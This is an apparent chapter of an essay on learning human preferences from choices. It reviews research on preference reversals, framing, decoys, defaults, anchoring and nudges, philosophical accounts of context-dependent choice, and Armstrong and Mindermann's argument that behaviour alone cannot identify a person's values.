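Other studies have found a link, including the one by Peysakhovich and his colleagues. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez reviewed the earlier research and found that about 40 percent of the correlations between games and behaviour outside the laboratory were statistically significant. The average correlation was .14, the same as Newcomb's figure for extraversion at summer camp. Single acts are unreliable measures, so behaviour in games would probably correlate more strongly with averages over many real acts of helping. But a learner given only Ana's choice to share half of ten dollars in one game could not predict well whether she gives blood or helps her neighbours.

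The two sets of findings are compatible if people treat anonymous strangers in experiments consistently but have other habits with friends, charities and colleagues. In experiments by Leider and colleagues, generosity to unnamed people predicted generosity to named ones. This fits the explanation because both kinds of gift took place in the same kind of experiment.

### When self-descriptions are steadier than choices

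People's descriptions of their own attitudes to risk are more stable than their choices in tasks, and the gap remains over longer periods. Mata and colleagues estimate that after five years, choices between lotteries correlate at about .2 with earlier ones, and self-descriptions at about .5. This runs against the usual reason for learning preferences from choices, which is that a choice has consequences for the person making it, while people can say anything.

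Self-descriptions also seem to predict some important outcomes. Mata and colleagues cite studies in which self-reports, or reports by people who knew the participants, predicted drug use, teenage pregnancy and financial security, even after allowing for intelligence and social background. Some of these studies measured related traits such as self-control. Few have compared self-reports with tasks directly, but so far there is no sign that tasks predict better.

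However, people's answers could stay the same over time and still be wrong. Mischel and Peake's students misjudged how consistent they were across situations. Similarly, someone who takes risks on ski slopes could describe himself as a risk-taker for decades while keeping all his savings in the bank.

Self-descriptions also leave out much of what a learner needs. If Ana rates her willingness to take risks at seven out of ten, we can guess that she takes more risks than someone who answers three. But we can't tell whether she would pay $30 to lower her deductible by $250, because her answer contains no prices or probabilities. To learn such trade-offs, an assistant would have to watch her choose or ask her about specific ones. The Alcoa data suggest that it should start with the choices most similar to the one it is trying to predict, since employees' drug insurance choices predicted their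 health insurance choices much better than their retirement savings choices did.

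## Which changes in wording or options alter what people choose?

An assistant that asks Ana about specific trade-offs must decide how to word each question and which options to offer her, and both decisions can affect her answer. Researchers call such changes in her answer context effects. Each one violates a condition that choices based on a fixed ranking of the options would meet.

### Choosing and pricing

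Suppose one bet offers a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. Another offers a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 students choose between bets in pairs like this one. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

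Someone who prefers the safer bet should set at least as high a price for selling it as for selling the riskier one. But 127 of the students set a higher price for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. This violates procedure invariance, the condition that equivalent ways of measuring preferences should give the same ranking.

In 42.5 percent of cases, students chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, while the opposite happened in only 3.1 percent. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because random mistakes should produce many reversals in both directions. Indifference doesn't explain it either, because the students described their preferences as fairly strong, and just as strong when they went on to reverse them.

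Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough for the odds. Choosing between bets involves no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this explanation. The more the riskier bet's prize exceeded the safer bet's, the more often people priced the riskier bet higher (a correlation of .55), but the size of the prizes had almost no relation to which bet people chose. People also look more at probabilities when they choose and more at amounts when they set a price.

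In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money after careful instructions and several chances to reconsider. Eleven still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who had chosen the safer bet three times but priced it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. Someone could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for 400. He would lose 150 points, and the same trades could then be repeated. Of the eleven students who reversed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after seeing how such trades could lose them points, and two refused to change any answer.

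Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas in a later study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor incentives or confusion had caused the effect, but their 1979 experiments reproduced it.

### Gains and losses

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose to save 200 for certain. A second group chose between the same programmes, described by the number of deaths. Only 22 percent chose the first programme when it was described as one under which 400 people would die.

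The result violates description invariance, the condition that people should rank the same options the same way regardless of wording. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the same effect, though only a little over half as large as in the original.

Although each person saw only one version, we can estimate the minimum and maximum share of people whose choice depends on the wording. If the two groups were alike, at least 50 percent of people (72 minus 22) would choose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. The total share whose choice depends on the wording could be as high as 94 percent, if 72 percent switch in this direction and 22 percent in the opposite one. Few context effects are this large. When wording changes the share of a group choosing an option by two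 percentage points, we can be sure only that it changes the choices of at least 2 percent of people.

### Decoys

An option can affect what people choose even if nobody wants it. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 students to choose between products, such as a cheaper beer and a higher-quality one. Some students also saw a decoy that was clearly worse than one of the two products but not the other.

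To see why the decoy shouldn't matter, suppose a buyer values a beer at its quality rating minus w points for every dollar it costs.

| | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating | Value if w = 20 | Value if w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper beer | $1.80 | 50 | 14 | −4 |
| Better beer | $2.60 | 70 | 18 | −8 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 | 4 | −14 |

The better beer scores higher if w is below 25, and the cheaper beer scores higher if w is above 25. The decoy is always worth ten points less than the cheaper beer, so it never scores highest and doesn't affect which of the other two does. Even if w varies between buyers and from day to day, adding the decoy can't lead more buyers to choose the cheaper beer unless it changes w.

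Regularity is the condition that adding an option can't increase the share of people who choose an existing one. The Boltzmann formula that many value-learning methods use is stricter, because it implies that adding an option doesn't change the ratio between the shares of any two existing options.

The students' choices broke both conditions. Adding a decoy raised the share choosing one car from 44 to 66 percent, so a learner using the Boltzmann formula would rate that car below its rival based on the choices made without the decoy, and above it based on those made with the decoy. Across six kinds of product, the average gain was 9 percentage points.

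The effect was smaller when the same people chose with and without decoys. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. In 432 of 552 cases they picked the same product both times. In 69 cases they switched away from the product the decoy was meant to help, and in 40 they switched to it. In the other 11 they had first picked the decoy. If switches unrelated to the decoy are equally likely in either direction, the decoy accounts for about 29 choices (69 minus 40), or 5 percent. This may be too low, because Huber and colleagues suspect that some students repeated their earlier choices.

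Decoys seem to work much less well when people can see or taste what they are choosing. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies. The decoy effect appeared in four of the five that described the options only in numbers, but in none of the 27 in which people could experience at least one attribute directly, for example by tasting a drink or looking at a photograph of a hotel room. When televisions had numerical ratings for picture quality, adding a decoy raised the target's share from 33 to 57 percent. When people saw sample pictures instead, adding a decoy lowered the target's share from 53 to 35 percent, although this fall could be due to chance.

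The attraction effect also occurs when products are described with graphs instead of numbers. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, tested 2,293 people with 24 displays, half of them bar graphs, and found the effect in 23. Among people who chose one of the two main options, 62 percent chose the one the decoy favoured when the display used numbers, and 58 percent when it used graphs. The effect was also weaker when the decoy and the product it favoured were not next to each other. But a bar graph still makes it easy to compare products one attribute at a time, which is harder with a taste or a photograph.

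Real shops offer more than three options. *Attraction effect in crowded decision spaces* (Marini and Paglieri, 2025) reports that decoys still work in larger sets, and that two work better than one, but that adding more weakens the effect. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) looked for decoy effects in 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain, comparing pairs of equally popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings. When one wine in a pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on sale, its share rose by roughly 1 percentage point. The effect almost disappeared among customers who bought wine often.

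Because these customers were not in an experiment, Devine and colleagues had to infer which wines were on the shelf from what other people bought in the same shop that day. Errors in those inferences could explain some of the difference from laboratory results. Even so, a learner that assumed the laboratory effect applied to Ana's shopping would probably overcorrect.

### Defaults

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. Changing the default often has a large effect on which option people end up with, even though people with a fixed ranking of the options should end up with the same one either way if switching is easy. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 that when an American company began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically, 86 percent of them participated, compared with 49 percent of people hired in the year before the change. Most of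 the employees enrolled automatically also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund.

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested defaults for organ donation in an online experiment in 2003. When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed to be donors, and when they had to opt out, 82 percent remained donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79 percent agreed. The opt-in figure was 37 percentage points below that, while the opt-out figure was 3 points above it. An observer who saw only the opt-in figure would conclude that most people did not want to donate.

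In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though the effects varied widely. A large effect on the first decision may not last. James Choi and colleagues estimated in 2024 that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6 percent of income, partly because many people withdraw their savings when they change jobs.

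Experience may weaken people's tendency to keep what they already have. In a 2003 study, the economist John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two souvenirs at random and offered to swap it for the other. If the starting souvenir didn't matter, about half should have swapped. About 45 percent of professional dealers did, compared with about 23 percent of other visitors. The dealers may have learned to ignore what they happened to own, or people who already think this way may be more likely to become dealers.

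### Arbitrary anchors and orderly choices

The effects described so far show up as inconsistent choices. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed that context can also shape choices that look consistent.

In one experiment, 55 business students first said whether they would buy products such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, each at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. These digits are close to random, so they should be unrelated to how much someone wants a keyboard. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one.

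In another experiment, people listened to an unpleasant sound and said whether they would hear it again for a payment of 10 cents or, in a second group, 50 cents. They then named the lowest payments they would accept to hear the sound for different lengths of time. People who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40 cents on average, and people who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents. Both groups asked for more money to listen for longer, and the gap between them did not close as they named more prices.

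Suppose Ana took part. A learner would see her consistently ask for more money as the sound gets longer. Her answers would meet the usual conditions of consistent choice, so the learner could fit a reward function to them and estimate precisely how much she dislikes a minute of noise. But if she had started from a different anchor, the same method could have produced a different price with equal confidence. Her answers would show that she dislikes longer sounds more, but not that she had a particular price in mind beforehand. The learner could detect this problem only by comparing answers that began from different anchors.

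Later studies of anchoring have often found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that anchors had little influence on how people priced common goods and lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and List repeated the experiment with unpleasant sounds and found a much smaller effect, which chance could explain. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof found no effect in 2020 when a large sample of people priced a bottle of wine after considering an obviously random amount. A 2021 meta-analysis of 53 studies still found a moderate average effect.

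So the original numbers are a poor guide to how far an anchor will move a typical price. But whatever the size of the effect, orderly choices don't show that someone has a settled preference, because a person who picks an arbitrary first price and then adjusts it sensibly would also make orderly choices.

### How large are these effects on average?

Most evidence on the average size of these effects comes from research on nudges, which change how people encounter a choice but leave the options and prices much the same. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined many such studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If people were evenly split between two options without the nudge, and their inclinations followed a bell curve, an effect of this size would raise one option's share from 50 to about 67 percent.

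The average came from 447 effects in 212 publications. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that most studies of nudges have reported positive effects, often statistically significant ones. This could mean that nudges usually work, or that researchers and journals tend not to publish the failures.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using models that estimate how likely journals are to publish different results and whether small studies report larger effects. The average effect size fell to 0.04, which would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50 to about 52 percent. It was 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study.

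| | Before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Giving information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Changing how options are arranged, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Helping people follow through, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Across all nudges, the corrected data fit an average effect of zero about as well as a small positive one. There was evidence that the average effect is zero for nudges that provide information and for those that help people follow through. For nudges that change how options are arranged, the evidence was inconclusive, and the average effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.43.

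An average can also hide large differences between nudges. The blog Data Colada objected that combining such different interventions produces a number with little meaning. Maier and colleagues found that effects varied in every area except finance, so some nudges may work well even if the average one doesn't. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion and treats defaults as one of the few exceptions.

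Large field trials avoid much of the publication bias if researchers can include all of them. In 2022 Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos analysed 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two American organisations that test nudges for governments. The average nudge raised the behaviour it was meant to encourage by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Hardly any of the government trials changed a default, so the results are weak evidence about defaults. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues corrected for publication bias in research on climate-related behaviour and found no evidence that nudges without financial rewards work (*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, 2026).

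Context may still matter to value learning despite these averages. Many nudges are letters or reminders to do something, such as pay a bill, and they can fail because people are busy or don't read them. Someone asked to choose between two programmes or two bets has to read the wording of the question. For a learner that asks questions, experiments on framing and pricing are therefore more relevant than trials of reminder letters.

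### Do people have preferences before someone asks?

We can interpret context effects in two ways. People may hold preferences that context distorts, in which case a better question would reveal them. Or people may often have no ready-made preference and form one when asked, using whatever the question draws to their attention. Slovic set out this second view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995).

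The preference reversals fit this account well. The students gave contradictory answers even when they felt strongly, had real money at stake and could reconsider. One explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when setting a price, "which gave me two different perspectives on the problem". If he had a preference before either task, it isn't clear which answer, if either, reflected it.

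The first view gets more support from cases where people know what they want. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that how easily a nudge moves someone depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. Decoys barely affected frequent wine buyers, and anchors did not stop students from valuing the rare wine above the ordinary one.

High stakes alone may not help much. Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi very large rewards for accurate answers in tasks that included anchoring. The students took 40 percent longer but hardly did better. Unlike questions about preference, these tasks had correct answers, but the result suggests that effort doesn't make up for the lack of a good method.

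The evidence about experience is harder to interpret, because both views predict that context will matter less to experienced people. A frequent wine buyer may have discovered a taste she always had, or she may have settled on a favourite years ago, perhaps because of a discount, and bought it ever since. To tell these apart, we would need to give similar people different first experiences and see whether their choices converge. If their choices stay different, the first experience probably created the preference.

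Each view may be true of only some choices. Ana may know without thinking that she would rather help a friend than buy another coat, but have no idea how many dollars an hour of quiet is worth to her until an assistant asks. Context can influence her most when she must turn a feeling into a number or weigh things she has never compared, and an assistant needs her answers to such questions to make trade-offs on her behalf.

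## When is a context-dependent choice a real preference?

Some choices that change with the context reflect what a person really wants. In an example by the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket. She wants it but leaves it, because taking the last one would be rude. If the basket held two apples, she would take one.

A guest takes an apple when there are two but takes nothing when there is only one. Her choices break contraction consistency, the condition that an option someone picks from a larger set should also be their pick from any smaller set that contains it. In the data this looks just like a decoy effect, since an option that nobody takes makes another option more popular. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as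 the person's objectives, values or norms.

The options can also provide information. In a 1957 example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu lists only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also lists frog's legs. He may think a restaurant that serves frog's legs cooks steak well. If so, his tastes are the same and only his belief about the steak has changed.

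### Describing the options more finely

One reply to Sen is that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two. The guest can then consistently rank taking one of two apples first, taking nothing second and taking the last apple third.

But this reply works for any behaviour. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) shows why. If we label every option with its situation, such as "the apple in Monday's basket", each labelled option appears in only one situation. Choices in different situations can then never conflict, so some ranking will always fit them. But the ranking doesn't help predict the next choice, because the next situation will contain only options that the ranking doesn't include.

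The philosopher John Broome therefore proposed limiting which differences may count. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains the proposal with Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences form a circle. Maurice defends them by saying that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering is cowardly, which makes it a different option from staying home when he could have gone to Rome.

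On Broome's view, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's preferences are consistent if it is rational to mind looking like a coward. Otherwise, staying home is the same option both times and his preferences are irrational. By this standard, the guest's concern for manners would probably count as a relevant difference, but having just thought of a high number would not make a keyboard a different product, so it could not be used to defend an anchoring effect.

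But Broome's limit requires a standard for what it is rational to care about, and philosophers who follow David Hume deny that there is one beyond consistency. A standard that is too narrow would also dismiss real concerns. Suppose Ben eats lentil soup at one restaurant but refuses the same soup at another because the second kitchen also cooks pork. A learner that counted only taste, price and nutrition would treat his refusal as an error.

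James Dreier suggested consulting Maurice's own concerns instead. If Maurice doesn't care how mountaineering compares with staying home in particular, or has never noticed that his preferences form a circle, they are irrational. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer staying home, when the alternative was Rome, over mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, so he has to imagine it.

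Mamou objects that this test can fail people whose reasons are equally good. Mauricette has the same circle of preferences as Maurice, but she goes mountaineering because she loves skiing. She avoids Rome only when she could have stayed home, because then she gets homesick there. For her, the trip to Rome changes with the alternative, so a test about staying home misses her reason. To choose the right test, we would already need to know what she cares about.

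### Which properties matter to the person

Dietrich and List look for a fixed element in people's reasons. In their theory, a person sees each option as a bundle of properties and cares about only some of those properties. The person's ranking of these bundles is fixed, but context can change which properties an option has, as when an apple becomes the last one in the basket, or which properties the person cares about.

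They illustrate this with two dinner guests, Pauline and William. It is polite to take a fruit unless it is the last of its kind. Both guests rank every polite choice above every impolite one, and otherwise prefer bigger fruit. But William forgets about politeness when he smells chocolate. Suppose the basket holds two small apples and one big banana, and then someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear. The table shows the properties that matter to each guest.

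| | Small apple | Big banana | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauline, no chocolate | small, polite | big | apple |
| Pauline, chocolate | small, polite | big | apple |
| William, no chocolate | small, polite | big | apple |
| William, chocolate | small | big | banana |

If someone adds a second big banana instead of the pear, both guests switch to a banana, because taking one is now polite. Here the context has changed a property of the banana, but both guests care about the same things as before.

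The theory is testable only under two restrictions. An analyst who says that William cares about different things in two situations must point to a difference between the situations, such as the smell of chocolate. The analyst must also limit in advance which properties might matter. If the list includes properties like "being this apple in this basket", the theory fits any behaviour, just as labelled options do.

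Dietrich and List suggest that people like Pauline, who respond to how an option relates to its context, often show a sophisticated kind of rationality. They suggest that changes in what someone cares about, like William's, are often a sign of limited rationality, and they include framing effects among these changes. They don't claim that this always holds. Suppose, for example, that Ana considers how needy people are only after seeing a photograph of a flooded house. Her choices have the same structure as William's, but we might think the photograph reminded her of something she values, while the chocolate made William forget something he values. The theory describes both changes equally well, but it doesn't determine in which situation either person sees things properly.

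The same choices can also fit both kinds of explanation. Someone swayed by a decoy may always care about whether an option beats others on the list, in which case their reason is constant. Or the decoy may draw their attention to the particular respects in which one product is better than the decoy. Dietrich and List show that either account can explain the effect, and they leave the choice between the accounts to psychological evidence.

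The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related problem. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee always comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. She would make the same choices if she cared only about the colour of the cup. As with closeness and need in Ana's gifts, we could tell the two explanations apart only by seeing what she chooses when the features are combined differently.

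Dietrich and List would also use what people say about their reasons. They think people may know which properties they care about in a situation better than they know which features of the situation made them care. William might correctly report that he took the banana for its size, without realising that the chocolate influenced his choice.

### Keeping only the comparisons that survive

We could also leave the changes unexplained and rely only on choices that never conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose this for economists judging whether a policy makes someone better off. Their rule ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of the wording, default or other conditions of the choice. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, the rule leaves the two options unranked.

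The resulting ranking never contains a cycle, provided we know what the person would choose from every finite set of options. Suppose Maurice stays home when all three options are available. The rule then ranks home above Rome and Rome above mountaineering. It doesn't rank home against mountaineering, because he chooses mountaineering when those are the only two options and home when Rome is available too.

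The rule's drawback is that it can leave many options unranked. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it. Others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued it at a median of $3.12. Suppose Ana would value a mug at $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser. The rule ranks the mug above any sum below $3.12 and below any sum above $7.12, but it gives an assistant no guidance on whether to accept $5 for her mug. If an anchor changes her price for a keyboard, the rule leaves a similar range of prices unranked.

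Considering more conditions can only remove rankings, because the rule requires agreement across all of them. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choice might become essentially useless as a guide if we included every conceivable situation, so they allow an analyst to exclude some, such as those that confuse or manipulate people. But the choices alone don't show which situations to exclude. In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a snack for the following week and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. Someone could argue that hunger distorts the choice, or that people who have just eaten forget what it is like to be hungry.

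The analyst must also decide what belongs to an option and what is a condition of choosing it. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A red car is still red if a planner picks it, but a number Ana has just considered affects the choice only if she makes it herself.

Sen's guest is a difficult case for this test. She wouldn't be rude if the host handed her the last apple, so the rudeness lies in choosing it. The apple is then the same in both baskets, and her choices conflict because she refuses it when it is the last one and takes it when there are others. The rule therefore leaves the apple and nothing unranked, though an assistant that understood why she refused would know that the host could please her by giving her the apple.

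### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would choose without mistakes. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. A learner could apply the same idea by estimating the effect of each mistake and subtracting it from its data.

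Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats people as rational agents trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists have theories about the shell, such as how attention and hunger affect choices, but no theory of how the agent inside would think. They assume that it has consistent preferences. If we remove the effects of psychology, a complete set of preferences may not remain.

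The two prices for the coffee mugs look inconsistent, since there seems to be no good reason to value a mug twice as much because someone has already handed it over. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. More attention or information might not settle this either, because the students already knew what a mug was and what the money was worth.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. Energy companies often sell the same product at different prices, and when the pricing is complicated, many customers fail to choose the cheapest supplier. We can safely assume that people want to pay less for the same energy. We have no comparable basis for deciding how much someone should want a mug, or whether an apple is better than a chocolate bar.

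Defenders of the approach reply that it doesn't need a perfectly rational agent inside the person. If Ana picks an expensive energy supplier because she has misread the prices, we can explain the prices and see whether she switches. The claim that she would rather pay less is then about Ana herself in slightly different circumstances. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes people's actual preferences from informed and ideal ones, and defends the informed version against objections including the one about inner agents.

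Someone can also believe in true preferences while accepting that they may vary with context. Sen's guest may truly want an apple only if it isn't the last one. This weakens the objection, but we again have to distinguish her case from the effect of an anchor.

The dispute also concerns who holds the view under attack. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had presented the philosopher Daniel Hausman as a supporter of the approach, but in their reply to him, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse it. The objection is strongest against anyone who assumes that every choice has a single correct answer. A learner can avoid that assumption by correcting clear errors of fact and treating Ana's value for the mug as a range.

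### Asking people to think again

We could let people decide which of their conflicting choices to keep. We would show Ana that she valued the mug at $3.12 in one case and $7.12 in the other, explain how the two questions differed, and ask which price she stands by. If she says that neither being given the mug nor the wording should matter, then the difference is an artifact by her own standards. Sen's guest would say that she meant both of her choices. Endorsement on reflection therefore correctly counts choices based on manners as real preferences, and it requires no outside standard for what is rational to care about.

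One difficulty is that reflection doesn't always produce agreement, even about what consistency requires. In a version of a famous problem by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between A and B, then between C and D:

| Gamble | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | – | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people choose A and D, but these choices can't both maximise expected utility, as standard decision theory says they should. Let u be the utility of $500,000 and v the utility of $2,500,000, and let the utility of winning nothing be zero. Choosing A over B means that u is greater than 0.10v + 0.89u, so 0.11u is greater than 0.10v. Choosing D over C means that 0.10v is greater than 0.11u.

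Someone who chose A and D could revise either choice, and the theory doesn't determine which. They could also defend both, because winning nothing after giving up a certain $500,000 might feel much worse than winning nothing in a gamble that would probably have failed anyway. Maurice gave the same kind of reply about staying home.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer to this problem was rational, and that some changed their minds after reading an argument for one side. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites these findings, along with evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. The students who reversed their preferences between bets were similarly divided over whether to change their answers.

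A judgment on reflection is itself a choice made in some context, so we can test it like any other, by presenting the arguments in a different order or asking again on another day. If Ana keeps giving the same answer, that answer is much better evidence than her first reaction. If her answer depends on which argument she heard last, the reflection may have created her preference. A hungry worker reflecting in the late afternoon might also endorse a different snack than he would after lunch.

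### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

Even a complete record of Ana's behaviour, covering every possible situation, would not show which of her choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this by dividing a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns the person's wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. We observe only the result:

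planner(reward function) = policy

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One example is a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward function is. The earlier theorems about learning from several environments avoided this problem by assuming a known decision process. Without that assumption, observing behaviour in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can produce any behaviour in those too.

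Suppose Ana gives money to friends in need. All these descriptions fit everything she does:

| What Ana wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To help her friends | Sensibly, with some biases |
| Nothing at all | She follows her usual policy regardless |
| To perform exactly the acts she performs | She takes the act with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly the acts she performs | She takes the act with the lowest immediate reward |
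| To keep her friends from getting help | She makes the choices that would be sensible if she wanted the opposite |

The first description seems obviously right, but it can't be much simpler than the second, third or fourth. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Suppose the shortest program for Ana's policy is a million characters long. We can compute her policy by applying any correct planner to its reward function, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million characters. The second, third and fourth descriptions need only the policy itself and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as any correct description can be.

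The last description is about as simple as the first, because it only adds a minus sign to the reward function and another to the planner. Favouring simple explanations therefore doesn't reveal whether Ana wants to help her friends or to stop them from getting help, and acting on the wrong answer would be disastrous. Whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function that fits Ana's behaviour makes the results at least half as bad as the worst possible.

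Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible description is more complex than the empty ones. It must specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of choice. For example, an anchor seems to move the price of chocolate more than that of wine. It also depends on human judgments about what counts as a bias, which vary between cultures and even within one person. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still wouldn't favour the sensible description over its reverse.

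The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible description is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations like adding a minus sign take little code. Choosing a language that favours the right answer would require knowing the answer already.

They give a less artificial example with a poker player called Alice. She has a very strong hand that loses only if her opponent Bob holds two particular cards, but Bob is playing with great confidence. Alice stays in the game, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand.

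If we could examine how Alice decides, we might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when it is above one half. But we would need to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob. We could also watch her play when she knows what Bob holds. Her choices would then seem to show what she prefers, but only because we assume that she pursues her goal competently when she has the relevant facts.

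### Assumptions that would help

People constantly make assumptions like this about one another, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they can't be inferred from behaviour, and they hope that a small number would be enough to infer the rest from data.

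One useful assumption is that people are roughly rational unless there is evidence of a particular error. This rules out describing Ana as trying to keep her friends from getting help and always doing the opposite. The assumption can be less strict than the Boltzmann formula, which treats all errors as random and so counts a systematic bias as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one method that starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone with systematic biases.

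We could also assume that we know what people want in a few simple cases, and use those cases to learn how they make mistakes. If we assume households want to pay less for the same energy, their choices of supplier show how complicated prices confuse them. A learner could then correct for the same error when households choose a phone contract. This also requires assuming that the same process causes the error in both cases. Otherwise, the learner couldn't rule out that a household chooses energy suppliers sensibly but picks phone contracts that go against what it wants.

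For changes like the guest's, it would help to give the learner a limited list of features that can count as reasons, and to let the person correct the list. It might start with politeness, need and risk, and it would exclude the last two digits of a social security number. If Ben explains why he refuses the soup, the learner can add "which other dishes the kitchen cooks" to the list. This also assumes that what people say about their reasons is evidence of what they want, although under some planners their statements are as misleading as their choices.

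The assumption that errors carry over from one task to another can be tested directly, and the evidence on decoys gives reason for caution. Decoys seem to have little effect when people can see or taste the products. If a learner measured the decoy effect with numerical descriptions and then used the result to correct Ana's choice of wine at a tasting, it could replace her real preference with its own error.

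## Are broad values steadier than particular choices?

A learner that can't tell which of Ana's choices express what she wants could try to infer her broader aims instead. If those aims last longer and apply more widely than her choices do, the learner could work out new choices from them. Schwartz's theory of values, the one psychologists use most, defines values as goals of this kind.

### The circle of values

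The theory sorts ten basic values into two pairs of opposing groups:

| Group | Values | Opposing group | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | Conservation | security, conformity, tradition |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

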